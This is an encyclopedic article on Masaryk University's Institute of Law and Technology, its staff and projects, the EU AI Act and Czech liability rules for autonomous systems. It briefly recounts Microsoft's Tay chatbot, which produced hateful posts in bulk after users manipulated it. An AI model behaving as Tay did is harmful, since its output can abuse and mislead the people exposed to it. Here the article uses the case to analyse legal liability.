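# The Institute of Law and Technology at Masaryk University and its research on AI law

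## The institute, its people and its work for public authorities

The Institute of Law and Technology is a department of the Faculty of Law at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic. Its members teach and study information technology law, which covers data protection, cybersecurity, copyright on the internet, electronic evidence and, since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence.

The institute grew out of the Workgroup for Law and ICT (information and communication technology), a smaller unit that the faculty set up in 2005. According to a profile on the Bulgarian site netlaw.bg, the workgroup's tasks were to build master's courses in the subject, coordinate research with partners abroad and supply legal expertise to public and private technology projects. The institute under its present name dates from 2010, according to Masaryk University's *About Institute of Law and Technology*.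 Both units have a claim to be the first of their kind in the country, which makes sense if they are one team at two stages. The institute still provides expertise to outsiders, working with Czech and European courts, security forces, state authorities, law firms and consultancies.

### The people

Radim Polčák has written much of the institute's work on AI. He joined the university in 2003, took his doctorate in commercial law and later moved to legal theory, in which he became a professor in 2022. He was still head of the institute in about 2023, according to his CV from that time, Masaryk University's *Curriculum Vitae*. Matěj Myška, an intellectual property lawyer who has worked there since 2010, became head in 2024, according to the author biographies in Wolters Kluwer's *O autorovi / autorech* ("About the author / authors"). Polčák remains a professor at the institute and is the university's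 vice-rector for development, legislation and information technologies. He still held that post in July 2026, when e15 published an interview with him about the AI Act, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* ("We are not ready for the arrival of AI, says Masaryk University vice-rector Polčák").

Six other people matter for the institute's work on AI. Their posts below follow Masaryk University's *Members of the Institute*.

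| Name | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Harašta | senior assistant professor | legal informatics (the use of computers on legal texts), electronic evidence, cybersecurity |
| Jakub Míšek | senior assistant professor | privacy, personal data, open public-sector data, AI regulation |
| František Kasl | research fellow | cybersecurity, data protection |
| Pavel Loutocký | research fellow | online dispute resolution and its automation, electronic contracts |
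| Andrej Krištofík | doctoral candidate and research fellow | online courts, on which he has written with Loutocký |
| Veronika Příbaň Žolnerčíková | research fellow | legal aspects of AI; earlier a post in the Ministry of Justice's legislative department |

Jan Zibner, who has written on whether AI could have legal personality, is missing from the current list of members.

The institute is easily confused with the Institute of State and Law of the Czech Academy of Sciences, a separate research body directed by Ján Matejka. The two have shared staff. Příbaň Žolnerčíková has held posts at both, as has Tereza Novotná, who works on searching and processing legal texts by computer. Both worked on *Legal Obstacles for Big Data Processing in the Service of Artificial Intelligence*, a project that ran from 2021 to 2023 and surveyed companies and research centres about the laws that hindered them.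 They took part as researchers of the Academy's institute, and it was not a project of the Masaryk institute.

Members of the institute edit two journals. *Masaryk University Journal of Law and Technology* dates from 2007 and is published in English; Harašta has been its editor-in-chief since 2018. Its Czech-language counterpart, *Revue pro právo a technologie* ("Law and Technology Review"), followed in 2010, and Kasl has been its editor-in-chief since 2022. The institute's website also lists Myška in that role, but the entry is apparently outdated. Polčák has chaired the international conference Cyberspace since 2003, which makes it older than the working group. Myška now organises the national conference, České právo a informační technologie ("Czech law and information technologies"), which Polčák chaired until 2017.

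### Research projects on AI

Most of the institute's funded research is on subjects other than AI. Masaryk University's *Projects* has ten entries, ranging from copyright enforcement on platforms to quantum-resistant cryptography. Polčák is the university's researcher on the two most directly related to AI, CZDEMOS4AI and CEDMO 2.0.

CZDEMOS4AI runs from September 2024 to December 2029. It aims to build a "multi-agent AI avatar" for a small democracy, in practice four specialised assistants that people can consult in ordinary language, one each for history teaching, security and the media, law, and mental health and digital addiction. The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, which funds applied research, is paying 125 million Czech crowns, according to Charles University's *Umělá inteligence ve službách občanů* (2025) ("Artificial intelligence at the service of citizens"). The rationale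 for building the assistants in the Czech Republic is that the developers of the big commercial models do not primarily train them to fit Czech facts, practices and norms, so public institutions cannot safely rely on them for national matters. The project also draws on the political idea of "open democracy", which Charles University's *Beneficent Multi-Agent AI Avatar in a Small Democratic Society* explains as dialogue on values, transparency and public participation in relation to AI.

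On 8 June 2026 the teams let outsiders try the assistants for the first time, and the Prague association prg.ai described the day in *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* (2026). The history assistant struggled with questions from lay people, who ask differently from experts. The security and media assistant, which the team is testing on the Czech News Agency's material about the 2024 floods, seemed to give more specific answers than the usual tools. The legal assistant draws on a corpus of roughly 300,000 documents, and its developers found that the same question could produce markedly different answers, some of them contradictory. These early findings come from workshops and the teams' own impressions, without a measured comparison.

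The Brno law faculty is one of twelve participants in CZDEMOS4AI, which Charles University's Faculty of Social Sciences coordinates, but it is unclear how much of the work is Brno's. Matejka, at the Academy's institute, is responsible for the project's legal assistant. Neither the launch announcement nor the account of the June event mentions a task for Polčák or his faculty.

CEDMO 2.0 ran from September 2024 to April 2026 with funding from the Ministry of Industry and Trade under the National Recovery Plan. CEDMO, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, is a network that studies disinformation. Polčák's chapter *Umělá inteligence* ("Artificial Intelligence") in the 2024 textbook *Právo informačních technologií* ("Information Technology Law") uses the project's results, according to the chapter's first footnote.

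The Brno team's contribution is clearest in an earlier project, *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, which the Technology Agency funded from 2021 to 2023. Martina Šmuclerová, an international lawyer at Ambis University in Prague, was the principal investigator, and the other partners were the AI Center of the Czech Technical University and prg.ai. Míšek led the Brno team, which also included Harašta, Příbaň Žolnerčíková and Monika Hanych. At the time, Hanych also worked in the office that represents the Czech government before the European Court of Human Rights, and she represented the country on the Council of Europe's committee on AI.

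The researchers examined the life cycle of an AI system to identify the stages at which a violation of rights could begin. The remedy depends on the cause. If the training data are incomplete, a technical correction or a rule on data processing may be enough, whereas malicious use may call for a restriction or a ban. In a second phase, the team looked at where automation could help protect rights, in areas such as asylum, detention and police violence.

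The consortium sent the Czech government a report on risks and remedies in September 2022. The project's published record does not cover what the government did with it. The consortium later wrote recommendations for public administration and proposed a risk assessment table that lists, for each risk, the life-cycle phases it affects and ways to remove it. The Brno team presented its analysis of the draft AI Act, "Meaningful Regulatory Choices?", at Charles University in March 2023.

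### Advice to public authorities

Institute members' advisory work for public bodies has ranged in importance from a seat on a state commission to a single seminar.

The most prominent appointment was Polčák's as special adviser to the European Commission on robotics and data protection policy, from October 2017 to March 2018. It is also the hardest to check, because the lists of past special advisers that the European Commission (2026) publishes begin only with 2020. Masaryk University's *Curriculum vitae* (2019), his later CV and the Wolters Kluwer biography all list it, presumably based on information from Polčák himself. These accounts agree, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Special advisers work around 25 days a year on average, some of them unpaid, so the post probably took up little of his time.

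Polčák's six-month appointment fell between the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics and the Commission's 2018 response, which consisted of a communication on AI and a working paper on liability. The timing is suggestive, but the CVs give only the subject of the appointment, so it is unknown whether he influenced either Commission document.

His Czech appointments are better defined. Since 2022 he has been a member of the Legislative Council, a government advisory body headed by a cabinet member, according to the council's annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Legislativní rady vlády za rok 2025*. According to his Masaryk University CV, in the same year he also joined the Digital Team, which advises the deputy prime minister for digitisation, and became the Czech national expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental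 forum. He also sits on the appeals commission of the national cybersecurity agency. Only the Global Partnership post is explicitly about AI.

Míšek has done similar work in data law. He joined the appeals commission of the Office for Personal Data Protection in 2019. Since 2015 he has also worked with the state's e-government architects, first at the Interior Ministry and later at the Digital and Information Agency, on open data licensing and draft legislation. Polčák and Loutocký attend UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, as observers for the institute, not as delegates of the Czech state.

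Very little of the paid advice to public authorities concerns AI. Polčák's CV lists contracts, none later than 2018, with the City of Prague, the State Land Office, the National Security Authority and, twice, Military Intelligence. They covered public procurement of IT, the EU's directive on network security, and cyber-defence. Public money for work on AI came through research projects, such as the human rights project and an applied research project of the Ministry of Industry and Trade, under which an international expert panel reviewed the first draft of the AI Act.

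The human rights team also held a seminar on the AI Act for the Office of the Government on 31 October 2023, and Polčák has lectured at the Judicial Academy, which trains Czech judges. The seminar is evidence that officials were interested, but not of much more.

No confirmed source shows that a member of the institute helped draft the national AI strategy or the Czech statute that is to adapt domestic law to the AI Act. The big data project did set out to serve goals of the strategy, but it was the Academy's project. The Czech Telecommunication Office's leaflet *AI Act v ČR* ("The AI Act in the Czech Republic") describes the statute as still to come and deliberately minimal, with no national additions to the EU rules. The Legislative Council reviews government bills, so Polčák may well see this one, but that is a guess based on the council's function.

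### Machine learning and the three parts of AI law

Polčák bases his legal arguments on a simple account of machine learning, which he gives in *Umělá inteligence*. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions that the machine carries out. In machine learning, the programmer writes only the instructions for learning, and the system uses data to form its own operating code, meaning the rules by which it turns an input into an output. The programmer therefore does not directly determine how the system does what it has learned to do.

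Three properties follow, and the first is autonomy, which means that the system works relatively independently of its surroundings, including people. The law already has rules for harm from things that act without human direction, such as animals and machines. Polčák accepts the parallel but sees a difference in purpose. People get a dog for its company and a car to drive it, but they buy a robotic lawnmower because it cuts the grass without their attention.

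The second property is adaptability, meaning that an autonomous system can learn and adjust to its environment. Polčák does not separate learning during training from adapting after deployment, as the AI Act does. All machine learning systems learn during training, but only some keep changing once they are in use. Under the Act's definition, an AI system *may* adapt after deployment, so a model whose settings stay fixed after release is still an AI system. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can test a fixed model before sale with more confidence than one that will keep changing afterwards.

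The third property, a lack of explainability, is not in the statutory definition. Training produces settings for an enormous number of variables. Polčák compares them to the neurons of a brain, whose activity an observer can watch from outside but which is too complex for anyone to work out how a stimulus leads to a response. The programmer therefore cannot say why the system does what it does. This becomes a legal problem whenever a rule requires someone to prove how a system works, as a claimant seeking damages may have to, or requires the deployer to explain it to others.

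His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to Polčák, the company built Tay to write posts that were as popular as possible. Tay learned from posts that had already done well and adjusted to the reactions its own posts received. It soon produced hateful messages in bulk. Microsoft took it offline, tried to repair it, released it again with worse results and then shut it down for good. Polčák writes that if Twitter's users had most admired elegant essays on Greek philosophy, Tay would have come across as a distinguished philologist. He concludes that the difference between a philosophy machine and a hate machine came entirely from the data, not from the programmer.

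That goes too far, because someone at Microsoft chose popularity as the goal and live Twitter as the data source, and a more cautious engineer might have chosen differently. Polčák mentions the programmer's "basic assignment" as one cause of what happened, but he gives it little weight. It could matter a good deal for liability, since a court can examine a bad choice of goal or data source without knowing how the trained system works inside.

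Polčák divides the law of AI into three connected areas: ex ante regulation, ex post liability and rights to data. Ex ante regulation consists of duties that apply before and while a system is on the market or in use, whether or not it harms anyone; the AI Act is the main example. Ex post liability determines who pays once harm has occurred. Rights to data are the rules on who may obtain and use the material from which systems learn. Including them fits his view that data strongly shape a system's behaviour. If he is right, laws that open or close access to data also affect what kinds of systems exist.

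Polčák thinks the Commission partly understood this in its 2018 communication. It saw that Europe's advantage over the United States and China lay in the extent and richness of its data, and it looked for ways to open up the data held by public bodies and, with some foresight, by industry. He argues that no other part of the world comes close to what European institutions hold in cultural heritage. Yet the communication practically ignored copyright, although it was already clear that exclusive rights were among the main legal obstacles to using data for machine learning. The Commission did not point out that copyright works had no single EU-wide title and, unlike physical goods, no single European market.

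## The EU AI Act: regulating a technology or its uses

The European Union took more than seven years to move from its first political position on AI to the AI Act. The Commission's 2018 communication came near the beginning of this process, and Polčák describes the rest in *Umělá inteligence*.

### From the 2017 resolution to the Act

Polčák starts with the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on robotics. A few members and their assistants had followed the subject for years, and he credits them with an unusually deep understanding of it. The resolution opens with Frankenstein, Pygmalion and the Golem, and it mentions Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot". Its main topics are civil liability and a set of ethical principles that go back to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In October 2017 the EU heads of government devoted a few paragraphs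 to AI and blockchain in a document mostly about migration.

The Commission, then under Jean-Claude Juncker, answered in 2018 with a strategy that relied more on investment than on legislation. The most important basic models came from the United States and China, and the Commission hoped that private money for research would help Europe compete. It also expected that if the leading systems came from the EU, their developers would naturally build them on European values, and it would be easier to enforce people's rights against the companies that used them. Polčák notes that the leading models still came mainly from the United States and China in 2024.

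Ursula von der Leyen's Commission turned to legislation, although Polčák leaves open how much the text of a statute can do about problems of this kind. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Usable generative AI then arrived unexpectedly and helped to change the draft. Polčák dates ChatGPT's launch to autumn 2021, but OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council of the EU adopted its position on the Act. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The negotiators therefore had about a year to take ChatGPT into account. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

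Polčák faults the 2018 strategy for neglecting copyright as a barrier to training data, though he grants that nobody could have foreseen generative AI at the time. The final text of the Act does address copyright. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, as listed in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. These duties help rightholders but do not give developers easier access to copyright works, which was Polčák's concern.

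### What counts as an AI system

Polčák considers the term "AI" strongly metaphorical and therefore very problematic in the part of a legal rule that defines when the rule applies. People can disagree about whether a program is intelligent, but a company has to know whether the law covers its product.

Legislators rewrote the definition heavily between the first draft and the final compromise, and Polčák finds the result hard to understand. The official English wording, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has seven elements:

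- An AI system is "machine-based", meaning that it runs on hardware and software.
- It works with "varying levels of autonomy", so it has some independence from people, but the amount can differ.
- It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This element is optional.
- It has "explicit or implicit objectives". Developers may have written the goal down, or it may only show in how the system behaves.
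- It "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.
- The outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Nothing in this list depends on whether the machine is intelligent, so the complaint about the metaphor applies to the label more than to the test. Most of the elements rule out few systems. A thermostat is a machine that works without supervision, has a goal and makes decisions that change the temperature of a room. It falls outside the definition only because it follows a rule somebody wrote and infers nothing.

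It remains unclear how much inference is enough for a system to count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and call for assessing each system on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning. According to the law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, the vagueness is partly deliberate, because an open definition spares legislators from reacting to every new technology, though it also reduces legal certainty. Polčák's worry about legal rules therefore still applies, even if the metaphor is not the main cause.

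He also finds it almost strange how close the final wording came to the 2017 resolution, whose definition of a robot included autonomy, adaptation to the environment, an optional ability to learn and at least a minor physical form. After years of stormy negotiation, the physical form was more or less the only element dropped.

Polčák equates the Act's scope with machine learning, which is too narrow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first major amendment of the Act, lists AI technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One entry covers symbolic AI and expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have written down and may never have learned from data.

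### The objection to regulating a technology

The textbook records a dispute about whether AI should have its own law at all. The case against runs as follows:

1. Special legal duties should target danger. (Polčák does not spell this step out, but the argument needs it.)
2. Machine learning, unlike nuclear technology, is not dangerous in itself.
3. Lawmakers should therefore regulate the risky uses of machine learning and leave the technology alone.

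On the other side, supporters of a special law pointed to the technology's particular character, its growing importance and the wide range of rights it could affect. Polčák does not reopen the debate, and in his view the Act in effect proved both sides right.

The second step is only partly convincing, because some weaknesses come with the technology itself. The European Union lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as risks "inherent to AI systems", and Polčák himself treats the lack of explainability as typical of machine learning. These weaknesses cause serious harm only where something important depends on the output. A method that is harmless for sorting holiday photos, for example, becomes a threat when somebody uses it to sort asylum seekers. The law can therefore sensibly base the content of the duties on the technology and decide who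 has to meet them according to the use.

The first draft worked roughly this way, and it satisfied most of the experts who reviewed it. They sat on a five-member panel from a Ministry of Industry and Trade project (MU 0656/2020, under a call on AI for a safer society). The organisers expected the regulation of a technology to be one of the main points of contention, but to Polčák's surprise, only one member pressed the objection.

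He attributes the others' tolerance to the draft's layered duties. The lowest layer covered by far the most systems, and practically anyone could meet its duties without much trouble. Strict requirements began only with uses that posed a high risk to rights such as property, privacy, a fair trial, health or life. If a law covers a whole technology but requires almost nothing of its harmless uses, its breadth does little damage. However, four votes out of five are weak evidence for that argument, and the panel voted on a text that later changed a great deal.

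### Duties and classes

Polčák sorts the duties into three kinds. Light duties are "inclusive", or symbolic, because nearly everyone can comply. Strict duties are "exclusive" because only those who meet demanding requirements in advance may enter the market. Prohibitions ban both selling a system and using it.

The draft Act had three levels of risk. The final Act has five classes of systems and models, which Polčák considers less complicated than it looks. Legislators mostly split up the strict middle level and added some transparency duties to the lightest one. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

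| Class | Kind of duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | prohibition | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for two new bans |
| High-risk systems | strict | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Other systems | light | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | strict | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models without systemic risk | strict, but fewer duties | 2 August 2025 |

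Systems that interact with people, generate content, make deepfakes or recognise emotions are subject to transparency rules, whatever their risk class. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

The lightest duties turned out to be heavier than the panel assumed. From February 2025, every provider and deployer had to ensure that its staff had enough AI literacy to handle the systems they worked with. Companies complained, and the European Union accepted that the duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have only had to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a given level. This slightly weakens the claim that a broad law places no burden on harmless users,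 but legislators could fix the problem by rewording one article.

### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are harder to describe as regulating uses, because developers have duties before anybody has decided what a model is for. They must document how they trained and tested it and give information to companies that want to build on it, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties continue when someone integrates the model into another system.

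The use of a general-purpose AI model affects its regulation only in marginal cases. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its own model into its own system is exempt from the Act's rules for such models if it uses the model only for inessential internal processes, nobody's rights are affected and the model has no systemic risk.

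The objection still has a good answer for ordinary models. A firm that builds a high-risk tool on someone else's model cannot show that the tool is safe if it knows nothing about the model. The developer's paperwork is therefore a way to regulate the use, even though it comes before the use.

That answer does not work for models with systemic risk, which means a risk of harm on a scale that affects the EU as a whole. These are models with "high impact capabilities" and models that the Commission judges to be equivalent, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. In practice, the threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training. Above it, developers must also carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity, according to INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models*. The amount of computation triggers these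 strict duties whatever the model does afterwards. Anyone who defends the duties has to reject the second step of the objection and hold that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in itself. That may well be true, but the panel's majority did not have to argue it, because the layers of the draft depended on uses.

The 2026 amendment moved partly in the opposite direction. It took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and left it to the EU's machinery law, which is to receive equivalent safety requirements. One of the new bans covers systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but the EU deliberately did not forbid the underlying capability. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for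 that purpose.

### A recruitment tool as an example

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, a toolmaker builds the model into software that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the software to hire shop assistants.

The developer has had to provide documentation since August 2025, whether or not it knows of the toolmaker. The toolmaker may train the model further without automatically becoming responsible as the model's provider. But it is the provider of a high-risk system, because employment is on the list of high-risk uses. From December 2027 it must meet the strict requirements, including technical documentation and a quality management system. It also needs a written agreement with the developer on the information and technical access it requires to comply. The retailer, as the deployer, has little more to do for now than support its staff's AI literacy.

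If the software also chats with applicants, it must meet the transparency duty for systems that interact with people. If it reads their emotions during a video interview, it probably falls under the ban on detecting emotions in the workplace.

If the retailer instead set up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, without the toolmaker, it might itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would have to help with information and testing, unless it had already clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

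### The timetable and the 2026 delay

e15 interviewed Polčák on 3 July 2026, five days before the amendment was signed. According to e15's summary, he thought the Act had taken effect too early and that legislators were amending it before it applied. He expected the large technology companies to adapt, though with many exceptions. He also valued having European rules, because he thought nobody would talk to the Czechs about a purely Czech law.

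The remark about timing is accurate for high-risk systems but not for the whole Act. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponed them six days before that date. The first prohibitions, however, had already applied for 17 months, and the duties for general-purpose models for 11. Enforcement of both began only in August 2026, so the Act had had little effect on companies by the time he spoke.

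The European Union justified the delay by citing a lack of preparation. Technical standards, which tell a provider in detail how to meet the requirements, were late, as were the national authorities. Starting on time would have raised costs and put the rules' effectiveness at risk. The Commission had first wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it decided that standards or guidance were available, according to epravo.cz's *AI omnibus*. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will cause the same problem if the standards are late again.

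The main argument against delay is based on an exemption in the amendment. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. Once one unit is on the market, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. If the toolmaker sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged software for years, and the strict requirements will not protect the rejected applicants. The exemption existed before, but postponement gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The delay is therefore hard to reconcile with the legislators' assurance that simplification would not reduce protection.

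Polčák's "too early" fairly describes a law whose start date came before the standards. One could equally say that the standards and the authorities were too late, as in the Czech Republic. Czech negotiators were largely responsible for the delay to the regulation, as Sedlák reports in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence* ("Czechia negotiated a delay to the criticised AI regulation in Brussels"). The Czech Republic should have designated its own authorities by August 2025. A year later, the official who coordinates AI supervision at the Czech Telecommunication Office was still waiting for the national law, as she explained in Český rozhlas Plus' *EU znovu upravila regulaci AI. Jak se bude vymáhat?* (2026) ("The EU has changed its AI rules again. How will they be enforced?").

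The government was due to discuss the bill on 9 November 2026, with two disagreements unresolved. The ministry estimates the cost at more than 207 million crowns by 2028 and expects the office to need at least 24 new full-time posts, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) ("The telecommunication office will supervise AI. Czechia missed the EU deadline a year ago").

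### Data protection and data sharing

The recruitment tool also processes personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. The institute included this question in its September 2024 conference, where Soňa Matochová of the Czech data protection office spoke. Matochová argued in *AI Akt z pohledu ochrany osobních údajů* ("The AI Act from the perspective of personal data protection") that the two are separate bodies of law and that providers and deployers need to know both. Applicants keep all their existing rights, including those concerning fully automated decisions. Principles such as using data only for a stated purpose and using no more than necessary also apply to AI.

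The AI Act and the GDPR can conflict when a company looks for bias. To find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the toolmaker may need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to deployers and to other systems and models. A company may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, must not give anyone else access, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The amendment also lets deployers that have to assess the effect on fundamental rights reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

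The institute's contribution is clearer on data sharing, where Míšek worked on Czech legislation. In September and October 2024, he and Adam Jareš, the head of the legal department at the state's Digital and Information Agency, presented a bill on data governance, summarised in the Prague Technology Law Lecture Series' *Past Lectures*. The bill was meant to help the state know what data it holds, what it uses them for and how they move between offices. It was also meant to carry out the EU's Data Governance Regulation of 2022 by creating a procedure for safely reusing legally protected public data, such as personal data, confidential statistics, trade secrets and copyright works. Both the applicant and the office that holds the data would have to meet certain conditions. Such a procedure could give AI developers lawful access to some of the European data that Polčák considers the continent's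 main advantage, although the bill was not specifically about AI.

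## Liability for autonomous systems and the question of legal personality

The AI Act sets obligations for providers and deployers, but liability for injuries caused by an AI system depends on the EU's product liability rules and on national law. The Czech Civil Code has no rule written for AI, so lawyers have to apply its provisions on things, businesses and products to autonomous systems.

### What an owner has to supervise

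Polčák's comparison of a robotic mower with a dog and a car, in *Umělá inteligence*, has its main practical use in questions of liability. People buy robotic mowers so that they can be elsewhere while the mower works. There would be little point in buying one if the law required owners to watch it, but if the law required nothing of them, their neighbours would bear the risk. Polčák does not conclude either that owners must watch their mowers or that they have no duties at all.

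One solution is to shift the owner's duty of care from the mowing itself to choosing a suitable machine, setting its boundary properly and keeping it in repair. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Šustek and Šolc, 2025) gives a similar list for AI systems in hospitals, with hardware maintenance, software updates, cybersecurity and other safeguards that suit the system's purpose. A stricter option is to treat mowers like cars, whose operators have to pay for harm that originates in the vehicle's operation, however carefully they drove. One could defend this rule on the ground that whoever saves time by using the mower should also pay for the accidents.

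The chatbot Tay raises the question of the maker's liability. In the textbook, Polčák blames its hateful posts on the environment it learned from. *Jaký je ideální model odpovědnosti za autonomní systém?* ("What is the ideal model of liability for an autonomous system?", Tomíšek 2018) summarises an earlier conference paper in which Polčák also mentioned deliberate action by some Twitter users, a point the textbook leaves out. In March 2016, Microsoft likewise blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, and it took responsibility for not having foreseen it. The data did shape the result, but Microsoft also admitted an ordinary human oversight of the kind the law of negligence already deals with.

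### A mower injures a neighbour

If a robotic mower crosses an unfenced boundary and cuts a neighbour lying in the grass, the neighbour could try to claim compensation in four ways under the Civil Code.

| Route | Who pays | What the neighbour must prove, besides the injury | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (section 2910) | whoever broke a legal duty | the breach, and that it caused the injury; the Code then presumes negligence | there was no negligence |
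| Harm caused by a thing in and of itself (section 2937) | the person who ought to have supervised the mower, or else its owner | the injury came from the mower's internal properties, not from the way somebody used it | proper supervision |
| Business operation (section 2924) | the operator of a business | the business, or a thing used in it, caused the injury | all reasonable care |
| Defective product (section 2939) | the manufacturer, and anyone who put their brand on the mower | a defect, and that it caused the injury | nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, among others |

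Fault-based liability works well if the owner was plainly careless, such as by drawing the mower's boundary across the neighbour's lawn. A breach of the AI Act could also count as a breach of duty, but the 2026 amendment removed AI in machinery from most of the Act. If the owner did everything right, the neighbour cannot show a breach.

Section 2937 fits the accident better. The neighbour does not have to explain why the software classified a leg as grass, as long as the injury was not caused by how someone handled the mower. The owner can avoid liability by proving proper supervision. Polčák's comparison matters here because the less supervision a court expects for a machine that people buy to work alone, the easier this defence becomes. An owner who installed the updates and replaced the worn parts may therefore owe no compensation.

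The rule on business operations applies only if a business, such as a gardening company, runs the mower. The company could also be liable under section 2936, which requires anyone who uses a defective thing to perform an obligation to pay for the harm the defect causes. There is no defence to this liability, but the victim must prove the defect.

Proving a defect is also the main difficulty in a claim against the manufacturer. Šustek and Šolc argue that an AI system's normal error rate is not a defect, just as a car is not defective because it needs some distance to brake. This is convincing for a chatbot, whose users know that it makes mistakes, but less so for a mower, since few buyers would accept that a properly working one occasionally cuts people. The neighbour would still have to show that the machine failed, and the manufacturer may hold much of the evidence.

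### Making the operator pay

Tomíšek, an external doctoral student at the institute and a practising lawyer, thinks fault is the wrong basis for liability. His example is a self-driving car that has learned in a country where pedestrians obey traffic lights. In a place where pedestrians are less likely to obey them, the car fails to slow down at a green light and hits a person crossing on red. The cause could be the manufacturer's training, earlier unusual use or the normal behaviour of people where the car learned. The victim may be unable to prove which it was, and so unable to prove that anyone was at fault.

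Tomíšek would make the operator strictly liable, because the operator decides whether to use the system and what to use it for. If a maker sells a bank a general program for talking to customers, and the bank decides to let it give investment advice, the bank is better placed to foresee the loss. He would also require operators to carry insurance, as for motor vehicles, and let them recover money from the maker if the maker could reasonably have prevented the harm.

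The Code already has a rule that he considers suitable, section 2925 on especially dangerous operations. It covers operations where nobody can reasonably rule out serious harm even with proper care. Šustek and Šolc reject it for medical AI, partly because a doctor reviews the output and can correct it, and partly because the section is aimed at large-scale harm. The first objection does not apply to a mower, because nobody reviews its decisions, but the second probably excludes garden machines.

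Tomíšek wants the maker to be liable only when it neglected reasonable precautions. He argues that the maker would have no economic reason to invest in safety if no precaution could free it from liability. This does not follow from his own calculation, because a maker that pays for every injury still saves money when a precaution costs less than the compensation it would otherwise expect to pay.

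His argument from insurance is better. It starts from Polčák's observation that makers will mostly buy insurance. They add the premium to the price, and a maker that cannot predict how buyers will use its system has to allow for the worst case. Useful systems could then become too expensive for people who would use them safely.

### The EU rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in early 2025. Polčák's 2024 textbook presents the draft and the AI Act as the EU's two specific instruments on AI, so the book's account of liability is now partly out of date.

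The draft kept fault as the basis of liability and postponed any decision on strict liability for several years. According to Šustek and Šolc, its main innovation was that, when evidence about a high-risk system was missing or withheld, a court would have presumed that the defendant's breach of duty led to the AI's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The draft would not have changed strict or contractual liability, so its withdrawal makes little difference to the neighbour's claim under section 2937.

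The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, matters more. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. The old rules still apply to products sold earlier, such as a mower someone already owns.

The directive makes clear that software is a product, which Tomíšek had proposed for Czech law in 2018. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Victims still have to prove the defect, except in some cases, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence or the product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements.

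Šustek and Šolc expect the directive to be of limited use for medical AI because defects in such systems are so hard to define and prove. They may be too pessimistic. Under Article 10, courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These conditions fit systems whose workings nobody can explain fairly well, though much will depend on how willing judges are to use the presumption.

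### Whether existing law is enough in medicine

Šustek and Šolc, who teach at Charles University in Prague, argue that AI in medicine does not need a new law of liability as long as fully autonomous systems are not used in clinical practice.

Under the standard of care, a hospital is generally responsible for treating the patient correctly, not for whether the treatment works. Consulting ChatGPT about a case is legally like looking something up in a book, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision. A doctor who acts on an AI system's wrong output breaches the standard of care if a doctor with the relevant training could have recognised the error.

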